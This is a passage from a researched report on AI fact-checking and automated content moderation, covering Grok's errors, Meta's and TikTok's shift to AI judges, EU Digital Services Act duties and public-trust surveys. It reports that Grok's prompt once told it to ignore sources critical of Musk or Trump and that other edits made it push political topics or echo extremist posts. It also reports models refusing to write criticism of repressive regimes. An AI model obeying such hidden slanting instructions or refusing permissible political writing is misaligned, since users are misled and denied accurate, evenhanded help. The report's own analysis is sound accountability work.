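Grok has also made the opposite error of calling real news fake. In June 2025, California's governor posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles. The photographs were genuine and new, but Grok told users they dated from 2021, as Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes. Later that year, users spread a claim, inspired by Grok, that MSNBC had passed off footage of a 2017 march as new. The fact-checking site That's Nonsense compared details such as the leaves on the trees and showed that the footage was from 2025.

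In both cases Grok apparently mistook new images for older ones. By contrast, ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, described earlier, came from not searching for the news. A web search might not have helped Grok, because it would have returned older pictures of a similar scene.

Anecdotes like these can't show how common the error is. The closest estimate comes from Wack and Warren's check with Perplexity, which rated the post's central claim accurate in 36 of the 178 "false" verdicts from Grok that it could assess, or about 20%. Some of those ratings will be mistaken, and the sample wasn't limited to breaking news.

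Many tests of chatbots would not detect a tendency to reject true claims. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported surprisingly good results on 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. But all of the stories were false, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar claim would have done well. The company Forum AI ran a broader test, putting more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

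### Changes to Grok's instructions

An operator's instructions can also decide a verdict, and xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 are the best-known examples. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without approval and that the company had removed it. While the instruction was in place, Grok's answers about misinformation from either man would have left out the most relevant evidence.

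In May, Grok began bringing up the supposed persecution of white South Africans in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. It promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

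These explanations come from xAI, and outsiders can't confirm who made each change or why. In all three cases, xAI attributed the problem to instructions or surrounding code rather than the model's training. Publishing the prompts makes a line like the one from February easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal a leaning that the model acquired in training.

Outside these episodes, Grok's verdicts have not simply followed its owner's opinions. According to PsyPost, a study found Grok's judgments of contested claims very similar to those of other leading models. Grok affirmed that human activity is changing the climate and rejected the claim that Trump is truthful. Rayner, one of the researchers, said the team had not expected Grok to be so definite and that its answers did not fit well with Musk's messaging.

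## Company figures and staff accounts of automated moderation

Grok's answers on X are public, but only Meta can see which posts its AI judges remove or leave up, so outsiders have to rely on the averages Meta publishes and on what its employees tell reporters.

### Meta's move to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Each system would take over only after it had consistently done better than the existing method. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, which no review team had caught. Meta also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages covered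 earlier.

All of Meta's examples concern scams, impersonation, stolen accounts or solicitation. Hardly anyone defends these, so a model's opinions about politics or medicine are unlikely to affect the verdict. The examples are therefore weak evidence about how AI moderates hate speech or misinformation.

The change then went faster than "the next few years" suggests. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026) cites a June *Financial Times* report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to reach at least 90% automation by the end of the year. The newspaper had spoken to four people familiar with the plans, which also covered advertisements and could save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a summary on the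 Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), by the digital rights network APC, notes that Meta had announced 8,000 job cuts in May, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse.

Reviewers mainly saw the posts that older software was unsure about, so half of review requests is not half of all moderation. Language models are therefore taking over cases that need more judgement than the average post.

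### What employees told the *Guardian*

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises accounts from Meta employees that the *Guardian* published on 25 November 2026. The employees said that the AI systems often remove posts they shouldn't and have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One called the situation "really a mess". Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. Users also found it harder to get mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at the company.

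Employees can see things that outsiders can't, but their accounts don't show how often the system is wrong. They hear mostly about mistaken removals, since few people write in about correct ones, and those who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may harshly judge the system that replaced them. Their complaint about languages is specific enough to test, and it doesn't contradict Meta's 98% figure, because a system can accept posts in a language and still judge them badly.

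Meta told the *Guardian* that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless" and that everyone is subject to the same rules. Both statements could be true and enforcement could still align with an AI judge's beliefs, since that requires no political intent or separate rules.

The company also said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. It had already given the *Financial Times* the same two figures, so the "latest" tests may not have been new.

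### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta doesn't define "mistake" in its statement. The full phrase, "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content", probably refers to wrongful removals but might include missed violations. Meta also doesn't give the human error rate. If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, 13% fewer mistakes means an error rate of about 1.7%, and if they are wrong 20% of the time, it means 17.4%.

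The nearest published figure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one Facebook removal in 11 was a mistake. These figures cover removals by people and software together. Suppose human reviewers alone match the Facebook figure. Of every 1,000 posts they remove, 910 break the rules and 90 don't. An AI judge that finds 10% more violations would remove 1,001 violating posts. If "13% fewer" refers to the number of wrongful removals, it would also remove 78 permitted posts. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, which would fall from 9% to 7.8%, the judge would remove about 85 permitted posts.

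Either result would be a modest improvement. It could disappear once the system is in use, because a judge that is cheap to run lets a platform review more posts. If Meta had the judge review 20% more posts of the same kind, wrongful removals would rise from 78 to about 94, more than the reviewers made.

Meta also reports its mistakes as a share of everything people post, most of which nobody would think of removing, and this makes them look much rarer. It wrote in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram was removed incorrectly. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Those 53 million mistakes are a tiny share of "hundreds of billions" of posts but roughly a tenth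 of the removals.

Precision has not fallen since then. In that quarter it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, according to Meta figures quoted by Social Media Today. The later averages of 91% and 92% come from the period when language models were taking over half of the review requests. This counts against the idea that the change made wrongful removals more common everywhere, at least up to June, five months before the *Guardian* article. The averages include every other system that Meta runs, so they don't show that language models kept precision from falling. Averages can also hide short failures, such as a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a "very brief period".

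### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Meta measures precision by having people label a sample of removed posts. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third decides if they disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Meta hasn't disclosed whether the 13% comes from the same procedure. The company wrote in March that it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying the model.

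If the test treats those experts' decisions as correct, no model can outscore the experts, so the "humans" who made more mistakes are presumably ordinary reviewers. A mistake is then any decision that differs from how Meta's experts read the rules. This is a sensible standard for a company that wants its rules applied as it intended. But if the experts and the model share a bias on some issue, their shared errors count as correct.

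Labels can also change when the posts do not. In late 2025 Meta changed how it trained and organised its reviewers, and the measured share of Instagram views or posts with adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this apparent rise to the labelling. If a change in labelling can move a published figure by around half, a reported 13% difference between people and models needs to be accompanied by a description of who labelled the test posts and how.

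Meta has since begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. It hasn't announced that it uses AI to measure precision. If it did use AI for this, and the labelling model shared the enforcement model's errors, precision would appear to rise because the check had become less independent.

Even if every label were correct, an average error rate wouldn't show whose posts the errors affect. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on English posts and 20 on posts in other languages. An AI judge that makes 57 mistakes on the English posts and 30 on the others makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in other languages. Meta and its employees could therefore both be right. The same could happen with posts from two political sides, as in the earlier example of 10,000 posts. Meta's headline figures aren't broken down by language or viewpoint.

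### Mistakes during two election campaigns

In October 2026, Meta faced accusations of political interference in Brazil and the United States and mostly blamed technical errors. The cases, which Wallace describes, show how hard it is to identify a belief behind a wrongful restriction.

On 17 October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during the coalition's national day of action. Meta first attributed this to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly suspended the account. If either explanation is accurate, the suspension was a serious error, but no AI judge had assessed what the coalition wrote, so a model's beliefs about protest did not cause it.

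The Brazilian case is harder to dismiss because the newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that President Lula's accounts were restricted compared with those of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign told the electoral court that Meta had restricted his posts and favoured Bolsonaro. Its evidence included an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!". That looks like a misreading, since *presidiário*, Portuguese for "prisoner", closely resembles the word for president.

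Meta denied treating the candidates unequally, and Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed by candidate, which they thought undermined the technical explanation. The difference needs explaining, but a fault in one account's settings could cause it as easily as a biased model could. The prosecutors also said that Meta had not fully complied with an order to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. That explanation would help, but to show bias in the model, investigators would also need to see how it judged comparable posts about both men.

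### Training a judge on the work of people who leave

Meta says people train its models and check their performance. As the company replaces reviewers, it loses some of the people whose decisions the models learned from.

Replacing reviewers with a model may make little difference at first, because the model keeps what it learned from their decisions, including their mistakes. If reviewers regularly mistook a harmless regional phrase for a threat, a model trained on their decisions would probably remove it too, and a test that used similar decisions as the answer key would mark the removal as correct. Reviewers who argue about such a phrase might eventually get the guidance changed, but a model will not report such cases unless someone has asked it to look for them.

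New situations are a bigger problem because past decisions offer little guidance. When a new slur or political dispute appears, someone has to decide how the rule applies. A few experts could do this by rewriting the policy in the judge's prompt, but they would have to check that the judge follows the new text. Many judges failed to do so in the experiments with altered policies.

Appeals could give models new human decisions to learn from, but only if people decide the appeals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that someone who loses an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI, although Meta had promised in March that people would make the final decision in such cases. If the next round of training treats a model's own verdicts as correct, it will reinforce the model's errors.

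Meta says it will strengthen its specialised in-house team, which might be enough to keep its models from drifting away from what experienced reviewers would decide. This drift is still a prediction, because no published figures show whether it has begun.

### TikTok's automation and error rates

TikTok publishes more about its automated decisions. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million items in the European Union, 94.1% of them without human review, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). Its moderation staff for the region had fallen 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738. It had added 64 moderators since the previous report, so the decline may have stopped.

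"Automated" covers any software that acts without a person, including older classifiers, so the 94.1% is not the share of removals decided by language models.

Software made 93.8% of TikTok's removals in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct, Global Dating Insights reported. If the same accuracy held in the first half of 2026, the software wrongly removed about 2.3 million items in those six months. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but that figure describes its "moderation systems" as a whole, and TikTok began counting comments only in the second half of the year. The two figures therefore don't establish that the error rate tripled as the company cut staff. The comments may also explain much of the rise in removals, from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to 104 million a year later.

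TikTok's 97.6% isn't comparable with Facebook's 91%, because TikTok's figure covers automated decisions in the EU, while Facebook's covers removals by people and software worldwide. The two companies also have different rules, and each assesses its own decisions.

### What the EU's public records leave out

EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. Since the second half of 2025, the reports have had to follow a standard format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first of these reports from eight large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and found problems with data quality in all eight. Earlier research had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated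 moderation, but described the corresponding actions as not fully automated in a separate EU database.

That database is the largest public record of moderation relevant to this subject. Platforms must send it a statement for each action that affects a user, and the eight platforms sent 630 million in six months. Some statements arrived late: X sent almost none for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the period was 30.9 days, compared with 17.6 for TikTok and about one for YouTube.

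Each statement gives details such as the grounds for the action but doesn't include the post or allow anyone to trace it. A researcher can count removals for hate speech but can't tell whom the posts attacked or whether they broke the rule. The statements also don't cover posts that a platform reviewed and left up, so researchers can't compare those with the posts it removed. No public dataset found so far can be used to test whether AI judges on a large platform enforce its rules in line with their own beliefs.

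Some outside checks look at the posts themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears users' complaints about platforms' decisions, found the platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026). The companies don't make these judgments, but users choose which cases to bring, so the total can't be used to calculate an error rate or compare political sides.

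Platforms also have to publish risk assessments and outside audits every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of these documents, including the 2026 reports. An auditor with access to a platform's posts and verdicts could publish error rates by language and viewpoint while keeping the posts private.

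## Surveys and experiments on public acceptance

Even if a platform published its error rates by language and viewpoint, people would still disagree about what it should remove. Surveys and experiments show how much of that disagreement an accurate AI judge could settle and whether the public would accept its decisions.

### Why Democrats and Republicans disagree about removals

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, consider three possible reasons why Americans disagree about removing false political posts. The first is a "fact gap", where people disagree about whether a post is false. The second is "party promotion", where people want to keep a falsehood online because it helps their own party, whether or not they believe it. The third is a "preference gap", where one party's supporters want less removal than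 the other's, whichever party a post helps.

In the summer of 2021, the researchers surveyed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans, showing each of them two false headlines, one favouring their own party and one the other. A headline favouring Republicans, for example, claimed that Joe Biden had broken his own mask mandate hours after signing it. The researchers told respondents that independent fact-checkers had established that the headlines were false. They asked whether the platform should remove each headline, whether removing it would be censorship, and how accurate it seemed.

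| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the headline accurate when it favoured the other party | 11% | 21% |
| Rated the headline accurate when it favoured their own party | 25% | 32% |
| Wanted it removed when it favoured the other party | 75% | 34% |
| Wanted it removed when it favoured their own party | 64% | 34% |

Telling people that the headlines were false did not eliminate the fact gap. Respondents still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and they were more likely to believe those that favoured their own side, by 14 percentage points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans.

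Only Democrats showed party promotion. Their support for removing a headline was 11 points lower when it favoured their party. Democrats also found those headlines more believable, and Appel and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 62% of the difference, which would leave about four points for party promotion. The estimate assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both what people believe and what they want removed.

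The preference gap was far larger, at 41 points for headlines that favoured the other party. It was about the same among respondents who agreed that the headlines were false. Across all headlines, 65% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats considered removal censorship. These positions may not be permanent, because research from the 2000s found that Democrats more strongly preferred protecting free speech. All the headlines attacked politicians, so the gaps could differ for health claims or hate speech.

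An AI judge can have a version of the fact gap, because training can leave it with false beliefs that favour one side. It can also have a version of the preference gap, since some models flag more posts than others whatever the target. Party promotion is different because it requires wanting one's party to do well, and the experiments on political leaning don't show that any model wants this. An operator's instruction could produce the same pattern of verdicts, but the motive would then be a person's. The line telling Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump might have had this effect. Auditors could look for the pattern by comparing a judge's verdicts on claims it has rated false.

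Republicans and Democrats differ on how much content should be removed, so even an AI judge that never got a fact wrong would remove too much for most Republicans or too little for most Democrats. The platform has to choose how strict to be and write that choice into its policy.

Many people also object to a post without wanting it removed. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) analysed how 863 registered users judged ten uncivil comments from AOL's website. An AI system had published seven of the ten and held the other three for approval. Professional moderators made the final decisions and allowed five. Users chose to leave a comment up in 66% of their decisions. In about 35% of those cases, they said the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove, and in 8% they cited free speech or opposition to censorship.

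Users agreed with the AI system in 65% of decisions and with the professionals in 54%. This is weak evidence that the AI shared the users' standards, because a program that published every comment would have agreed with them 66% of the time. The AI's decisions were also provisional, since a person checked even the comments it published.

### Trust in wrong verdicts

A verdict is accurate if it fits the facts or the policy, and trusted if people believe it. Most of these surveys use "legitimacy" to mean that people accept a judge's right to decide even when they disagree with the decision. Legitimacy in this sense is a matter of public opinion, so a process can have it without deserving it.

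The clearest evidence that trust and accuracy can diverge is in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable.

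| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A true headline lost about as much trust when the chatbot called it false as it gained when the chatbot called it true. People resisted more when the chatbot called a false headline true. If people had trusted only accurate verdicts, the second and fourth rows would be close to zero. The mistakes were the chatbots' own and were not spread randomly across headlines, so the headlines they got wrong may also have been harder for people to judge.

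In an older experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The model called only 15% of the true headlines true, according to He and colleagues. When it mislabelled true headlines as false, people believed them less. People still believe such errors, though the errors have become much rarer. The chatbots of 2026, which had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, labelled 80 to 91% of true headlines correctly.

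People can also act on a verdict from a source they distrust. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), a news feature in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, describes a study of over 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%. Glauser adds that far less is known about how the public views AI fact-checking.

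### How a judge's reputation affects trust

People's trust in a fact-check depends partly on who they think wrote it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which AI had written a fact-check, their reactions divided by party for Grok but not for Perplexity. Showing Grok's name can therefore change who believes a fact-check.

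A chatbot can also be less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

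Belief in the claim fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with one. With the warning, 22% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 34% without it. Those who saw the warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening. The effect did not differ significantly between the parties. The model and its instructions were the same throughout, so the warning reduced people's trust without making the model less accurate.

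He and colleagues found a much weaker effect of political leaning, although they had built one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot and most participants noticed the difference. Trust in false headlines fell by a similar amount however far the participants thought the chatbot was from their own politics. True headlines that favoured the other side gained somewhat less trust when confirmed by a chatbot that participants saw as politically distant. The studies' results may differ partly because He and colleagues let people infer the leaning from a list of news outlets, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told them that the model was biased against their party.

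When people could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Platforms might please more users by offering such a choice, but the right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate.

Researchers disagree about which party's supporters respond better to AI fact-checks than to human ones. The University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both.

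Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement with…*, found the opposite pattern among Republicans. She recruited 1,450 of them to use a simulated social media feed with posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Across all types of label, however, engagement with misleading posts fell by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

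The two studies measured different things, since people can stop sharing a claim they still believe. The Colorado experiments also used news from 2020 and 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot. Jason Thatcher, one of the Colorado researchers, suggests that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable, while Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 2,049 people, in which warnings from AI lowered trust in false information modestly more than warnings from fact-checkers, other users or the platform.

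### Whom people want to decide

People who prefer AI labels may not want AI to make moderation decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users decisions supposedly made by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They chose both the decision and its supposed maker at random, so no process was more accurate than another.

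Of the participants, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial of the four, compared with 28% for experts. But only 30% called it the most trustworthy, and 34% called it the least trustworthy. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms for legitimacy, on a scale from 5 to 25. Some participants accepted algorithmic decisions only under conditions such as human oversight.

Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for these mixed feelings in *When an AI Says It Is False*. In their experiment with 291 Americans, trust in fact-checkers depended on two common beliefs about machines: that they are more objective and precise than people, and that they lack human judgment. Participants understood a system better when it checked claims against evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news. But when a machine checked evidence, they were also more likely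 to think it lacked the necessary judgment.

*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that they disagreed with a decision about whether a post was harmfully misleading. Participants then rated the legitimacy of various decision-makers on a seven-point scale.

| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
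|---|---|
| 30 representative citizens who pass a knowledge test and discuss the post | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Three users of the platform, without a test or discussion | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Respondents rated the algorithm only about 0.2 points above a coin flip, although few people would expect a coin flip to be as accurate. Republicans and Democrats gave similar ratings to the options without a human panel, but Republicans considered experts less legitimate than Democrats did. Republicans preferred the best citizen juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the expert panels.

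Neither survey described a language model that could read a policy and explain its verdict, so people may view today's AI judges more favourably. The results still show that a platform can't assume people will accept an AI judge just because it outperforms human reviewers in tests. A citizen jury could not review millions of posts a day, but it could help write the policy or label the posts used to test the judge.

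The outcome often matters more to people than the process. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, each one-point increase in agreement with a decision raised its perceived legitimacy by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the difference in legitimacy between experts and algorithms. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found something similar outside moderation. Their 804 participants read about AI systems that had flagged possible prejudice, for example by a loan manager who rejected unusually many same-sex couples. How much participants trusted the AI and how fair they thought it was depended partly on whether its verdict suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for people's general attitude to AI.

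*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* likewise finds that users, in this case 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, saw decisions as more legitimate when they agreed with the outcome. Who made the decision (an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society group) had little direct effect. Being able to contest a decision also made little difference on average, but its effect depended on whether users agreed with the outcome. Users saw algorithmic decisions they could contest as the most legitimate of all when they agreed with them, and as much less legitimate when they disagreed. Offering an appeal may therefore do little to win over users who disagree with a decision, who are the most likely to need one.

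## Who sets the rules, who can appeal, and which safeguards have been tested

An appeal can correct a mistake, even if it may not persuade a user who disagrees with the decision. The European Union requires platforms to offer appeals. Mistakes that come from a model's beliefs are harder to correct, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for those beliefs.

### Who decides what the judge believes

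The platform officially decides what is removed, because it writes the policy. But in the experiments with altered rules, many AI judges kept giving their usual verdicts, so the company that trained the model had in effect made those decisions.

Speakers at a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) said that language models concentrate power, because a handful of companies build the models that smaller platforms use. Meta can retrain its own model, while a small forum that pays for access to someone else's can usually change only the prompt.

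Even the company that trained a moderation model never wrote down most of the rules the model applies. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) describes AI moderation as "rules by the millions", a vast network of tiny rules that escapes traditional oversight. Lawyers usually distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as "drive carefully". A platform may write a standard against degrading content, which the model then applies through countless small distinctions that no regulator can read. One such distinction, from the HateCheck test, is the tendency to treat "women like you" as a personal remark and "trans people like you" as an attack on a group.

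Governments can also influence a model, sometimes without giving anyone an order. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) examined how models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI handle political criticism. The models refused to write criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The Board calls this "censorship by proxy", because one country's restrictions affect what a model will write for people elsewhere. The finding concerns what models refuse to write, so it is a reason to test whether AI judges remove political criticism that users post, but it doesn't show that they do.

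In Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, suggests that language models could help individuals or communities adjust moderation for themselves, as people already do on Bluesky and Reddit. But if all the communities use one model that is hard to steer, their different policies will produce much the same verdicts.

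### What EU law gives the user

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, leaves companies largely free to choose their own rules but regulates how they enforce them. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* reproduces the articles on individual decisions.

Article 14 requires a platform to publish its rules and describe its moderation tools, including "algorithmic decision-making and human review". The platform must enforce those rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard for freedom of expression. Enforcement that follows a model's beliefs seems to breach this duty, since posts that are alike under the rule get different verdicts. But the article doesn't mention a model's beliefs, and a user whose post was removed can't see how the AI judge treated similar posts.

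When a platform removes a post or shows it to fewer people, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the clause it applied, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision. It need not name the model or reproduce the prompt. A platform could therefore comply fully by telling a user that software removed the post under the hate speech clause, even if the model's beliefs determined the outcome.

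Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not leave those decisions to automation alone. The law does not say that a person must read every complaint, and it is unclear whether an employee who approves a batch of AI recommendations would meet this requirement. The restriction on automation applies only to complaints, so an AI judge may make the first decision alone.

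A user who loses can go to court or to a certified outside body under Article 21. The platform has to engage with that body in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement.

These rights help with single mistakes, but finding a pattern of mistakes requires data on many posts. Article 15 requires platforms to publish some of this data, in the form of indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language, but neither article requires error rates by viewpoint.

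Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act come closest to addressing an AI judge's beliefs. The final text from the Council of the EU requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to free expression, non-discrimination and elections every year, including how their moderation systems affect those risks. Platforms must also do an assessment before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks, which arguably includes replacing human reviewers with language models. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find, which may include testing and adapting their algorithms. A platform could test with paired posts, but the law doesn't prescribe a test.

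### Enforcement up to December 2026

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems during the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. These reversals show that appeals correct many mistakes, but 30% is not the error rate for moderation as a whole, because users choose which decisions to appeal. The figure also combines decisions made by people and by software.

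Appeals might correct more mistakes if users could explain themselves. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, made a preliminary finding that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence (Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta offered changes, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made them binding and gave Meta four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

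A text box could help correct an AI judge's misreadings, because a user can explain that a slur was reclaimed or that a photograph is recent. Explanations of unfamiliar words made judges more accurate in experiments by Alloula and colleagues. But an explanation will help less if the same model reads it and confidently believes otherwise. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes Martha Dimitratou, head of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to disclose who will check the evidence and what part automation will play. Her group has documented more than 700 complaints across Europe this year. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content.

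The Commission's other recent actions concern different duties, and none tests whether automated verdicts are objective. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, which outside audits need (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily faulted Meta's assessment of the risks from scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If it confirms that finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It could use the same articles against a poor assessment of an AI judge.

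The rules look stable for now. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, targets laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus*. A wider review of EU digital law is due in early 2027. The supervisor could change sooner. GALA's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a proposal to make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built into very large platforms.

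### Free speech law in the United States

In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government, and platforms are private companies, so a user whose post an AI judge wrongly removes has no free speech claim against the platform. The platform can invoke the First Amendment against a state that tries to control its moderation.

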